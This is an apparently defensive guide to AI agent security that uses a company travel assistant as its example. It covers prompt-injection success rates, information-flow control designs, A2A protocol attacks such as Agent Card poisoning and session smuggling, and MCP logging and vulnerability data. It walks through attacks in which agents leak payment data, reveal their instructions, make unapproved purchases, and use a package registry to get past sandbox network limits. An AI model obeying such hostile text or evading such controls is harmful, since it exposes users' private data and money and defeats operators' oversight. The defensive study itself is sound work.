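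The automated attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the texts that got through looked like routine office requests, such as one to log a change by deleting a temporary file. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block ordinary mail.

Prompting defences did no better. One repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on its original task. Attacks from a fixed set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this defence, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time.

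Companies can also train a model to ignore instructions in data. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, reportedly succeeded 2% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The adaptive attackers had large computing budgets, and those attacking filters could see how high a suspicion score each filter gave their text. Someone who sends one hostile email has neither advantage. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worthwhile for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

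Newer models resist prompt injection much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

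*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks from such competitions succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But when a group of AI agents searched for attack texts and shared notes, their strongest attacks still got through the most robust models. More capable models were also better at working together on attacks, so progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

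### Keeping the three abilities apart

If a session lacks one of the three abilities, an outsider cannot use it to steal data, whatever the text says. But it is hard to tell which tools have which ability. A web search brings text in, but it also sends the query out to whoever runs the search. In the chains that Zhao and colleagues tested, the tools for sending data out included those for creating an entry in a project tracker and a folder in a music collection.

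Attackers can also do more than steal data. Zhao and colleagues describe a message in a chat channel that leads an agent to run a command that gives the attacker control of the machine. In a variant, the agent adds a line to a start-up file, so the attacker's program runs again in every new session. These attacks need only outside text and one powerful tool. A company therefore needs separate rules for tools that run commands, delete files or spend money.

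### Information-flow control

Banning every combination of the three abilities would make many assistants useless. Information-flow control instead tracks data by labelling it by source and sensitivity, and blocks forbidden transfers regardless of what the model outputs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual labels, an integrity label that marks data as trusted or untrusted and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it.

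When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is untrusted. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result. Suppose the employee and the accountant may read the expenses file, and the employee and a hotel may read an email:

{employee, accountant} ∩ {employee, hotel} = {employee}

The symbol ∩ means "those in both lists". A summary that draws on both sources may go only to the employee, and the host blocks any call that would send it to the hotel.

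These labels can block too much when used alone. Once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it generates afterwards is labeled untrusted, including the tool calls the employee wanted. CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, address this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tools.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how CaMeL works:

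1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program for the whole job.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If the program has to find a price in an email, it passes the email to a second model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, which the planning model never sees.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the arguments came from and who may read them, and refuses the call if the company's policy forbids it.

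A hostile email can still produce a wrong price or affect which of the planned steps the program takes, but it cannot add a step that emails the expenses file to a stranger. The planning model reads tool descriptions directly, so a poisoned description could still corrupt the plan, and CaMeL does not replace checking and pinning.

FIDES plans one step at a time, which suits jobs where the next step depends on what an email contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a meeting to the calendar if one of the latest three emails asks for it. FIDES hides the emails from the planning model. A model without tools reads them and answers yes or no to the question "Is there a meeting request?" The planning model sees only that answer, which leaves hardly any room for a hidden instruction.

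Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o and 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off. With the policies on, the benchmark counted three successes, but the team examined them and judged that none was a real attack. All the attacks followed a fixed pattern, so the test did not include attackers looking for gaps in the policies.

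### The cost in completed tasks

| Defence | Study | Change in tasks completed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before data moves between servers | Maloyan and Namiot | −6.8 |
| Banning such movement | Maloyan and Namiot | −32.4 |
| Label checks alone, office tasks | Costa and colleagues | −38 |
| Label checks alone, travel tasks | Costa and colleagues | +3 |
| FIDES, office tasks | Costa and colleagues | −16 |
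| FIDES, travel tasks | Costa and colleagues | −29 |
| CaMeL, with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 | Peters-Gill and colleagues | −13.4 |

The studies used different tasks and models, so small differences between rows mean little. None gives a comparable figure for filters or training. The main drawback of filters is that they also block legitimate text.

Surprisingly, label checks alone did not measurably lower performance on the travel tasks, because the policies allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read outside text, as long as no private data went to the wrong person. FIDES did worse on the same tasks mainly because GPT-4o mishandled the variables. It completed 41% of them with GPT-4o and 68% with the reasoning model o1. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a similar pattern for CaMeL, which lowered performance by an average of 21.6 points across five models but 13.4 for the two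 strongest.

### Relying on the model or on the system around it

The results for the strongest models make a good case for relying on training. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried 949 attacks on each model. Without CaMeL, none succeeded against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. CaMeL reduced Fable 5's rate to zero, but that isn't worth losing 13 points of useful work if the attacks in the test resemble real ones.

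*INFUSE* (2026) also supports this side. It tested command-line agents with versions of CaMeL and of Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make. Nine of ten comparisons showed no clear improvement over an undefended agent. Progent also cut completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models with data. Meta SecAlign did bring a measurable improvement. The researchers limit these conclusions to their own command-line versions. A likely explanation for the weak results is that one command-line tool can read, change and send almost anything, so rules about which tool may run restrict little.

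Training can also help against attacks that labels cannot stop. If a hostile email leads the assistant to write a misleading summary for the employee, no data goes anywhere forbidden, so only a model that recognises the trick can prevent this.

On the other side, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that when training is the only safeguard, permission to act depends on how the model interprets a text. An attacker can keep trying new texts until one works, as the swarm of agents did. A correct check outside the model ignores wording, so it gives the same result however often the attacker rephrases the request.

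It is less certain that real systems have correct checks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls confidence in such defences premature, because their published results come from attacks that predate the defences. An attacker who knows the system would look for a mislabelled source or an outbound channel the designers missed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports such a failure, in which agents used a shared package registry to communicate between separate sandboxes and get around network restrictions.

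*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) adds that current benchmarks can make defences look safer and more useful than they are. It argues that system-level design is valuable mainly because it makes an agent easier to analyse, and less because it promises complete security.

For most companies, the sensible choice is to use both a well-trained model and fixed rules, and to divide decisions between them by how serious a mistake would be. The model can judge which fare suits the traveller, where a mistake does little harm. Sending private data out, paying and deleting are hard to undo, so those actions need a rule that the model cannot override.

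### Separating the travel assistant's jobs

The company has already denied the mailbox connector permission to send and cut off the expenses connector's internet access, but the assistant as a whole still has all three abilities.

| Connection | Brings in outside text | Reads private data | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses file | Sometimes, in pasted invoices | Yes | No |
| Mailbox | Yes | Yes, travel mail | No, drafts only |
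| Flight search | Yes | No | Yes, in its queries |
| Visa agent | Yes | Only what the assistant sends it | Yes |

An email from a stranger could lead the model to open the expenses file and copy the figures into a message to the visa agent. The company can prevent this by splitting the work into two sessions. One session plans the trip with the mailbox, the flight search and the visa agent, and has no access to the expenses file. The other has only the expenses connector and receives the price, date and currency of each booking as separate values. The assistant then can't check a fare against the remaining budget by itself, but the employee can type in a spending limit.

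The planning session still combines strangers' emails with private travel mail and a way to send data out. The host should therefore accept only two airport codes and a date in a flight search, and no free text. A hostile instruction could still leak a few letters of private mail through the choice of airports, so the host should also limit the number of searches.

Messages to the visa agent can't be restricted as tightly, and one of them has to include the passport scan. The employee should see the recipient, the full text and every attachment before approving each message, and the administrator should disable "always allow" for them. A visa application takes only a handful of messages, so the employee can realistically read them all.

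With this arrangement, the company can start without CaMeL or FIDES. It would need one of them, or at least label checks, if it later wanted a single session to handle both the expenses and the trip. Before using real data, the administrator can put an invented figure in the travel mailbox and send a test email asking the assistant to pass the figure on. If the figure appears in a flight query or in an unapproved message to the visa agent, one of the rules has a gap.

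## Handing work to another agent

The travel assistant's rules limit what it can send to the visa agent, but not what the visa agent can send back. A flight-search connector normally just answers a query. The visa agent has its own language model, so it can ask the assistant a question, read the answer and choose its next question based on it. If the visa agent's operator is dishonest, or a hostile document has misled the agent, it can keep trying different approaches on the assistant until one works.

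Some earlier protections don't work when the company hands a task to another agent. The company can pin a tool definition because the definition should stay the same, but an agent's replies are supposed to vary. The company also can't inspect the visa agent's instructions or tools. MCP servers differ from agents only in degree. Unit 42 notes that these servers usually keep no history and run ordinary code without a model, but a connector's author could add both history and a model.

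### What one visa application takes on trust

Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* reproduces an example in which a booking agent pauses a task to ask for the customer's origin and destination. The question is ordinary text, so the client's model reads it and generates an answer. A visa application involves several such exchanges.

| Step | What the company takes on trust |
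|---|---|
| The assistant loads the visa agent's card | The skills are real, and the text contains no hidden instructions |
| The assistant logs in over an encrypted connection | The visa firm has kept its keys safe |
| The assistant sends the dates and destination, and the visa agent opens a task | The firm keeps this conversation apart from those of other customers |
| The visa agent pauses the task and asks for a passport scan | The application needs the scan |
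| The assistant sends the scan | The firm uses it only for this application |
| The visa agent asks for permission to use another service | The request comes from the firm, not from an unknown agent behind it |
| The visa agent sends progress updates | Each update is genuine and new |
| The visa agent returns the completed form | The form is correct, and its text will not mislead the assistant's model |

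Encryption and login protect the connection, but most of the other assumptions depend on the firm's conduct, the quality of its software, or the judgement of the assistant's model.

### Instructions hidden in an Agent Card

Keysight, which sells network-testing products, ran the best-known test of a poisoned card. Its *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a simulated hotel booking in which the host agent could delegate tasks, run Python code and send data to any web address.

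1. The host collected the cards of all remote agents in advance. The description on one card contained hidden instructions.
2. A user asked for a hotel and supplied a name, travel dates and payment card details.
3. The host put the request, the list of tools and the full text of every stored card into the model's context.
4. The model generated a call that sent the whole booking to the attacker's address. It then delegated the booking to the hotel agent as usual.
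5. The host ran both calls.

The delegation still went ahead, so the user had little reason to suspect anything.

Later accounts have overstated the test's result. theorydelta's *A2A Agent Card Skill Descriptions Are an Unprotected Injection Surface* (2026) credits Keysight with "100% exfiltration rates" and lists the result as independently confirmed. Keysight's article contains no such figure. It describes one successful attack, without naming the model or giving the number of trials, and then presents a Keysight product feature that simulates the attack. The test shows that a poisoned card can work, but not how often it would work against a current model.

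LevelBlue, a security company, tested a related attack on a host whose model chose among several dummy agents by reading the cards that described them. The text on one card led the host to pick the attacker's agent. LevelBlue points out that such an agent could collect the user's data and return false results, which the user or another program would then act on.

The A2A specification leaves this gap open because it does not restrict the wording of a card. In Keysight's test, however, the host was responsible for much of the damage because it copied a stranger's text into the context and gave the model a tool that could send data anywhere. The theft would also have failed if the model had ignored the instruction. Signing cards does not help because, as theorydelta points out, a poisoned card is still poisoned after it is signed.

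The simplest remedy is for an administrator to write a one-line description of each approved agent and give the model only that. The host's software can still read the addresses and login methods from the card. Writing the descriptions by hand is easy for a company with one remote agent. A directory of thousands would need a program to write them, and if that program used a language model, hostile text in a card could mislead it too.

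An administrator who reviews only the public card may never see the text that the assistant receives. After logging in, a client can fetch an extended card, and the A2A Protocol specification recommends using it in place of the public card for the rest of the session. The visa firm may show different extended cards to different customers, so the review has to use the assistant's own login.

### Session smuggling

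In 2025 Unit 42 described agent session smuggling, in which a malicious agent slips instructions into a conversation that a client agent started for a legitimate reason. The researchers built a financial assistant that could see a user's investments and buy shares. It delegated research to a second agent, which played the attacker.

In one demonstration, a user looked at their portfolio and then asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market. The assistant passed the request to a research agent, which replied with a series of harmless-looking questions. In answering them, the assistant gradually revealed its system instructions, its tools and the user's entire conversation. The log contains 17 entries between the query and the final answer, but the user would have seen only the news summary.

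The other demonstration was quicker, taking four log entries. The research agent added "processing requirements" to the same kind of request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares without asking the user. The attacker had to know that the assistant had a tool for buying shares, but could have learned that from public information or the first attack.

Unit 42 found no flaw in A2A itself and expects the same problem in any protocol that retains conversation history. The model failed by answering questions that a news summary did not require, and the host failed by letting a purchase go through without approval. A2A does make the attack harder to notice, because a remote agent is supposed to ask questions. Unit 42 built both agents and reports no success rate, so the demonstrations are weak evidence of how a well-defended commercial assistant would respond.

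A visa application would give an attacker even better cover, because visa forms can ask about employers, income and earlier trips, so a question about the employee's salary would look normal. The travel assistant is less exposed than the financial one, because it cannot open the expenses file in the same session and the employee approves each message to the visa agent. But an attacker could still get any answer the employee thought was reasonable.

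### Conversations without an owner

The visa agent gives each conversation a context identifier, which a client can quote later to start a new task with the same history. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, argue that this can give one customer access to another's conversation. Suppose a stranger with an account at the visa firm learns the identifier of the employee's application, quotes it in a new message and asks for a summary. If the firm's software does not check who owns the conversation, its model may answer from the employee's data. The stranger could also leave false information for the model to use later.

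In March 2026 the GitHub user amit-raut reported the same weakness in A2A's Python development kit in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*. A maintainer replied that the protocol does not tie a conversation to one user and that each agent's developer decides who can access it. A second maintainer said that version 1.0 of the kit tracks the owner of each task but never uses a context identifier to fetch or store data. The second maintainer did fix some unsafe patterns in the project's sample code.

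Lotfi and colleagues blame the specification because they read its mandatory access rules as covering only tasks. That reading is a little strict, since the A2A Protocol specification requires an authorization check on every operation and applies its rules to "tasks and other resources", which could well include conversations. But if careful readers disagree and the official samples needed fixing, the rule should be clearer. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server tie each conversation to its creator and reject anyone the creator has not authorized.

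The attacker needs a valid identifier, which might come from a leaked log. The travel company cannot fix the visa firm's software, but it can ask for two test accounts and check whether one can continue a conversation started by the other.

### Forged and repeated messages

Encryption stops an outsider on the network from reading or altering A2A messages. An attacker would need a stolen login or access to a machine that handles the decrypted text to forge one.

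Messages can repeat even without an attacker. If the connection drops after the assistant submits an application, the assistant can't tell whether the visa firm received it and may send it again. Each A2A message has an identifier, but the specification doesn't require agents to use it to detect duplicates, although any developer can add that check. A firm that doesn't check could file two applications and charge for both. Someone who had copied the message and a working login could cause the same result on purpose by resending it.

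The usual remedy is to sign each message together with the time and a number that the sender never reuses. The receiver then makes three checks:

1. The signature matches the message.
2. The message is less than, say, five minutes old.
3. The number has not appeared in the last five minutes.

The expiry time limits how many one-time numbers the receiver has to store for the third check. At 100 messages a minute, it has to store 500 numbers instead of every number it has ever received. A2A_EX, a library for building A2A software, recommends timestamps, one-time numbers and expiry times for progress updates. A2A specifies how to sign cards but not individual messages, so two companies have to agree on how to sign messages. The visa firm could also avoid most of the harm by accepting only one application per passport and trip.

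### Abused callback addresses

For a long task, the client can give the remote agent a web address for updates. A malicious client can enter somebody else's address. The agent then sends updates to the victim, or to a machine inside the agent's own network that outsiders cannot reach. Svix, which sells a service for delivering such messages, points out that A2A has no step in which the client proves that it controls the address.

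The specification recommends that agents refuse private addresses. Lotfi and colleagues assume that everyone follows every recommendation, but still count callback addresses among A2A's flaws. The remaining danger is a public address that belongs to a third party. Implementations can also get the check wrong. A2A_EX advises developers to look up the domain again for each delivery, because the domain's owner can point it to a harmless machine during the check and to an internal one afterwards.

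A card's task address carries a similar risk for the client. amit-raut also reported that the Python kit sends messages to whatever address a card lists, even an internal one. The maintainer objected that companies legitimately run agents at internal addresses, so the kit could not block those addresses. Another maintainer moved the proposed check into a separate change.

An attacker who knows the assistant's callback address can also send the assistant false updates, such as a notice that the visa has arrived. The specification requires clients to check the credentials that come with each update. Ghumare recommends a separate secret for each callback, so that an attacker who obtains one secret cannot forge updates for other tasks.

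The travel assistant does not need callbacks. A visa takes days, so the assistant can ask for the status once an hour over its own connection. This is slightly less efficient, but it leaves no callback address for an attacker to abuse.

### Permission requests from further down the chain

A remote agent that needs a login or a person's approval partway through a task can pause the task and ask its client to arrange the authorization. If the client is an agent working for someone else, it can pass the request on to them.

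Suppose the visa agent has passed work to a photo-checking agent, which asks for access to the travel company's document store. To the assistant, the request appears to come from the visa agent, because A2A identifies only the immediate sender. Lotfi and colleagues rank this loss of identity as one of their two most severe findings. The employee can't tell which agent is asking for access, and a malicious agent in the middle could keep any credentials that pass through it.

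The specification recommends sending credentials directly to the agent that needs them. If they have to pass through other agents, it recommends making them usable only by the one that needs them. Lotfi and colleagues object that this is hard when the request does not identify the agent that started it. A better model would not fix this, because the gap is in the specification. Lotfi and colleagues propose adding a signed record of the whole chain of agents.

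Ghumare describes two further limits. A paused task does not in itself authorize anything, and an approval given during one pause does not cover later messages. The travel company can be stricter and refuse all such requests. If the consulate's website needs a login, the employee can log in there themselves.

### Loops and runaway delegation

Delegation can also form a loop. The visa agent might send a document to a translation agent, which asks a legal agent about a term, and the legal agent might send the question back to the visa agent. All three then wait for each other, and none can detect the loop because each knows only its immediate caller. Lotfi and colleagues list this deadlock among their findings, along with the lack of any time limit on a paused task. Neither problem requires an attacker.

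A loop of waiting agents costs little, but branching delegation can be expensive. Suppose every agent splits its job into three and delegates each part, down to *d* levels below the first agent. The number of tasks is:

1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3ᵈ = (3ᵈ⁺¹ − 1) ÷ 2

If each agent that receives a task hands out three more, three levels of delegation produce 40 tasks in total, and ten levels produce 88,573. At ten cents per task, the bill would rise from $4 to nearly $8,900, and a malicious client could trigger it with one short message. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* lists resource exhaustion among the attacks on A2A applications.

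A hop counter in each message would help. It would hold the number of further delegations allowed, and each agent would subtract one before passing work on. The A2A specification is partly at fault because it has no standard way to convey delegation depth. A dishonest agent could reset the counter, so every operator also needs its own limits on time, spending and tasks per customer. The specification recommends rate limits but leaves the details to developers.

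### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

A hidden instruction can tell an agent to repeat it in its replies. The next agent then receives the instruction from a familiar partner over the normal channel, so the attacker does not need access to that channel. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which one manipulated image, given to a single image-reading agent, jailbroke more than a million others as agents passed it on. The survey also cites similar results for agents that exchange text.

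Whether an instruction spreads or dies out depends on *n*, the number of new agents each compromised agent writes to, and *p*, the share of those agents that obey the instruction and pass it on.

R = n × p

If each compromised agent writes to five others and half of them obey, it compromises 2.5 more on average (R = 2.5), and the tenth round alone compromises about 9,500 agents (2.5¹⁰). If only one in ten obeys, R is 0.5, and an outbreak reaches two agents on average, including the first. These rates are invented, and real agents often write to the same partners repeatedly, but the calculation shows that models can stop a large outbreak without resisting every attack, as long as R stays below one. Attackers can still use a small outbreak to steal private data, such as a passport scan.

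The main weakness here is that models obey such text and hosts put one agent's output into another agent's context unchecked. A2A only carries the message. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related attack path in a mathematical model that joined MCP to A2A. In the model, a hostile tool result influenced an agent that delegated work, and another agent ended up with more authority than its original grant allowed. Neither protocol kept a complete record of how this happened.

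### Whether models trust other agents too much

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested whether it matters who sends a request. It kept the agent's design constant so that only trust between agents could explain a successful attack. When another agent made the request, every model tested ran a malicious program, even though the request contained no injection or other trick.

The 100% rate has a more ordinary explanation than blind trust. An agent with a tool for running commands is often there to run them for other agents, and it may have no way to check why they want a command run. The test also used models from 2025 or earlier.

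More recent work suggests that models are bad at assessing one another's reliability. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that models rely too much on other agents' opinions, even when those opinions are wrong and contradict the model's own knowledge. The models were also swayed by superficial cues in the current conversation instead of favouring agents that had been right before. A host's developer should therefore not expect the model to learn which partners are reliable.

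*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines how an agent's displayed identity affects who gets consulted and who gets authority. In one scenario, GPT-5.6-Luna coordinates the review of an add-on that contains prompt injections. It must consult two agents, labelled GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, one of which has instructions to disregard the risk. The paper warns that models can favour agents from their own family. If so, an attacker could gain influence by choosing the right label, and hosts would do well to hide brand names from the model.

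These 2026 studies examine how models weigh other agents' advice, but they don't settle whether a model is more persuaded by a sentence from another agent than by the same sentence in an email. The travel company doesn't need the answer, because it should not let either source authorize a payment.

### Knowing who is speaking

In mutual authentication, both sides prove their identity, for example with digital certificates. This would keep an impostor from posing as the visa firm and collecting passport scans. A2A requires the remote agent to authenticate every request and recommends that clients verify the agent's certificate. It supports certificates on both sides as one of several login methods.

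Authentication verifies an agent's identity, but not whether the agent can be trusted. It would have made no difference in Unit 42's demonstrations, because the research agent was the one the financial assistant meant to call. Unit 42 recommends checking identity but acknowledges that this does not stop an attacker from subverting a trusted agent.

Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the Agent Network Protocol, which had the strongest built-in identity checks of the five protocols they studied. They paired it with MCP and with A2A and tested each pair against four security requirements. Both pairs failed three of the four. The identity checks worked, but they could not limit what a verified agent wrote or how far it delegated its authority.

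### Typed replies and messages that drift off topic

The assistant can refuse to hold an open-ended conversation. The two companies could agree that the visa agent may request only items from a fixed list, such as a passport scan, travel dates or an employer's letter. The host would then pass the model a code for the item and discard any other text. A choice among eight items carries three bits of information, far too little to hold a hidden instruction. A2A already supports structured data, so this needs no change to the protocol.

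However, a real application may raise a question that is not on the list. The host can show such questions to the employee, who can answer them without involving the model. Typed replies can also be false. The visa agent could still request a bank statement that the consulate does not need, if bank statements are on the list.

Unit 42 suggests a more flexible method called context grounding. The client records the purpose of the original request and ends the session if the remote agent's messages stray too far from it. This might catch a news agent that asks about tools, but it would be less likely to catch one that asks which shares the user owns, because that seems relevant to a market report. Unit 42 gives no test results for this defence.

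Software can also score each message for trustworthiness. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) does this using a small language model's attention, meaning which parts of the text the model draws on. Detection stayed above 70% even when three of the four agents were malicious. The agents were answering physics questions, where a lie contradicts known facts. These results may not carry over to the visa agent, because an unnecessary request for a bank statement doesn't contradict any known fact.

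### Approval and limits outside the model

Unit 42 considers human approval through a separate channel the most effective defence. The host pauses the action and shows it in a fixed part of the screen or in a phone notification, where the model cannot write anything. If the model wrote the confirmation itself, a hostile agent could influence the wording, and a purchase of ten shares might appear as "Complete the market update?"

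Requiring the user to approve purchases would have stopped the second Unit 42 demonstration. To stop the first, the user would also have had to approve outgoing messages, which would be tedious when the assistant consults other agents all day. The travel company already requires this approval for messages to the visa agent.

A limit on turns would have cut the first demonstration short, since the financial assistant revealed its information gradually. It would probably not have prevented the purchase, which took very few steps. Limits on turns and delegation depth mainly reduce how much information leaks or how much money is spent, but they are still worth setting because they are easy to add and work regardless of what the messages contain.

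### What formal analysis can find

In formal analysis, researchers turn a specification into a precise model of states and permitted steps, then look for a sequence that ends in a forbidden outcome. Lotfi and colleagues used language models to extract 929 statements from A2A 1.0 and reduced them to 37 states and 76 transitions. They assumed that everyone obeys every rule and turns on every optional safeguard, so any remaining attack must come from the design.

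Their automated search and checks produced 16 candidate flaws. Three of the researchers reviewed them by hand, rejected four and removed a duplicate, which left 11 out of 15:

precision = 11 ÷ 15 = 73.3%

They also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of all real flaws that the method finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With a precision of 73.3%, an F1 score of 84.6% requires 100% recall, meaning that the method missed nothing, which nobody can know. A comparison with simpler methods is more informative. A language model that read the same specification without the formal model proposed nine attacks, and all nine failed the same checks.

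The researchers also had a computer check their proposed fixes for three of the flaws: conversations without an owner, identity lost along a chain, and skills that nobody has verified. In each case, the attack worked under A2A's existing rules and failed once they added the fix. This is good evidence that the fixes address the flaws as modelled. Some would be hard to introduce; verified skills, for example, require a third party willing to vouch for them. Lotfi and colleagues have reported their two most severe findings to the A2A project, whose steering committee has responded.

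Zheng and colleagues combined formal models with tests of real software. Their 13 tests of an A2A development kit supported four findings: the kit did not limit how far an agent could pass on its permissions, require explicit consent, keep a complete audit record, or manage the end of a credential's life. They class these as design gaps, not violations, because A2A does not require the missing controls. The tests used version 0.3.25, which predates A2A 1.0. The formal search covered at most 12 operations, so longer sequences could reveal more problems.

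A formal model can show that no rule prevents an agent from obeying a hostile message, but developers also need experiments like those on tool poisoning to estimate how often a particular language model would obey.

### Attacks outside demonstrations

Attackers have already used malicious connectors and skills against real people, but the evidence for attacks through A2A conversations comes from laboratories. Unit 42 had not seen session smuggling in real use when it published its research. Keysight and LevelBlue attacked systems they had set up themselves. Lotfi and colleagues and amit-raut report flaws without naming victims.

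The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring. Few companies publish Agent Cards, so attackers may have had more rewarding targets. Session smuggling would also be hard to notice, because the user gets the answer they asked for.

### Rules for the visa agent

The travel company can protect itself fairly well because it has one remote agent, a signed contract and a task that leaves time for checks.

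1. **Replace the card's text.** The model sees only the administrator's description: "Prepares business visa applications for India." The host ignores changes to the card until the administrator has read them.
2. **Agree on the questions.** The contract lists the documents and facts that the visa agent may request. Anything else goes to the employee.
3. **Name everyone who receives the data.** The visa firm must say which other companies will see the passport scan and may not add any without permission.
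4. **Set limits.** The host allows ten exchanges per application and alerts the employee if the task has made no progress for two days. The trip to Mumbai has a fixed date, so a stalled application could be as harmful as a leak.
5. **Keep logins and payments out of the conversation.** The employee pays the firm and logs in to government websites directly.
6. **Keep the finished form away from the model.** The employee opens the form, checks it against the passport and submits it. The assistant needs to know only that the application is complete.

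Before sending a real passport, the administrator should connect the assistant to a test agent that makes improper requests. The test agent can ask for the assistant's list of tools, request a second traveller's passport and keep asking questions after the tenth exchange. The host should block all three attempts, even when the model would comply.

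## Monitoring, reporting and repairing flaws

A connector that passed every test when the company installed it can become dangerous later if someone finds a flaw in it or its operator changes the code. Employees can also add connectors without telling anyone. To respond, the company has to know which connectors it has and what they have been doing.

### An inventory with owners

The NSA advises organisations to keep an inventory of every MCP agent and tool they have deployed, with its version, patch history and known security concerns. When a flaw becomes public, an administrator can look up whether the organisation is affected instead of searching every laptop.

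A small company may most need to record who owns each connector, which the NSA's list does not include. If nobody is responsible for the flight-search connector, a warning about it can sit in a shared mailbox for weeks. It also helps to record where the connector's author publishes security notices, which accounts the connector can use, and where to cancel that access.

*MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) suggests building the inventory from the configuration files of programs such as Claude Desktop, Cursor and Visual Studio Code. The administrator records each server's transport, address or start-up command, version, and the names of its environment variables but not their values. The paper also recommends a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program. Without one, a company may know that it runs version 2.3 of a connector but not that this version contains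 a faulty library.

### Scanning for connectors nobody registered

The NSA recommends regular network scans for servers that need no login, run versions with known flaws, lack the company's approval or have unrestricted internet connections. Servers can move to a different port (a numbered entry point on a machine), so the company should compare each scan with the last. The NSA names four scanning programs but gives no figures on how many servers they miss.

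A simple test is to request a server's tool list without logging in. Trent treats any successful request as a problem to investigate. A refusal doesn't prove the tools are secure, because they may have weaker protection than the list. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* points out that a server can hide a tool from some users and still run it when they call it.

A network scan would not find the expenses connector, because it does not use the network, so the administrator has to search configuration files for connectors of this kind. The scan would also miss a remote connector on a stranger's machine, which the administrator has to look for in outgoing traffic. In a company of twenty people, the configuration files are the best place to start.

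### What to log

The NSA says many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational details. It recommends logging every tool and model call with the exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result.

The host should write this log, since a malicious connector could falsify its own, and the assistant should have no way to edit it. Suppose a client complains that a stranger knows the address of a confidential meeting in Mumbai. The address was in the travel mailbox. The administrator searches the log for it and finds this entry:

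| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry | 44, in planning session 217 |
| Time | 2 March, 10:42:07 UTC |
| User | Employee 318 |
| Agent | Travel assistant 4.2, with the exact version of its model |
| Action | Message to the visa agent about application 9051 |
| Destination | The task address on the approved Agent Card |
| Parameters | The full message, which includes the meeting address |
| Outside text in the context | Entry 41 (an email) and entry 43 (a question from the visa agent) |
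| Approval | Employee 318, at 10:42:05 |
| Result | Message accepted, with a hash of the reply |

Entry 43 shows that the visa agent had asked only for the travel dates. Entry 41 is an email from an unknown sender with an instruction to include the meeting address in all visa correspondence. The administrator now knows what left the company, who received it, who approved it and what probably caused it. The log does not prove that the email influenced the model, but the administrator can test this by repeating the session with and without the email. The company has to ask the visa firm for its records of application 9051 to find out how the address got from the firm to the stranger.

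The host should keep the full text of outside content for a limited time. If it had kept only a hash of the email and the employee had deleted the message, the sender's instruction would have been lost, because nobody can recover the text from a hash.

Such a log is itself a risk because it will contain passport numbers and private mail. The company should leave access tokens out of it, restrict who can read it and delete old entries. Keeping entries for ninety days is a reasonable starting point for a small company, although an attack that stays hidden for longer would be hard to trace.

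The host's log can also miss changes that a connector makes to a request. With postmark-mcp, the log would have shown an ordinary email to the intended recipient, because the connector added the blind copy afterwards. The extra address would have appeared only in the email service's records, so an investigator has to compare those records with the log.

Some alerts can run automatically. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) suggests watching for characters with a special meaning in commands, file paths that lead out of a folder, and unusually large inputs. None of these checks would flag the message in entry 44, which is ordinary English. Rules based on the travel assistant's normal work would probably catch more, because it does so few things. For example, an alert could run when it writes to the visa agent after an application is complete.

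### What the vulnerability records show

He and colleagues also assembled a dataset of publicly recorded MCP flaws. They searched the CVE catalogue for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" and found 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026. Removing duplicates and invalid entries left 108. Of these, 72 were about something else with the same initials, such as a chip component. Another eight mentioned MCP only in passing, and four were incomplete or unconfirmed, which left 24.

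Command injection was the most common type, accounting for seven of the 24 flaws. Five more let a caller reach files outside the permitted folder, and four let an attacker run code in some other way. Eleven of the flaws were in servers, eight in clients and five in SDKs. In 18 cases, the software failed to check its input properly. These are old mistakes with known fixes, and an attacker can exploit many of them without going through a language model.

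The researchers rate 87.5% of the flaws as high or critical in severity. That share may reflect how flaws are reported more than it reflects MCP itself, since people are less likely to request a CVE for a minor fault in a hobby project.

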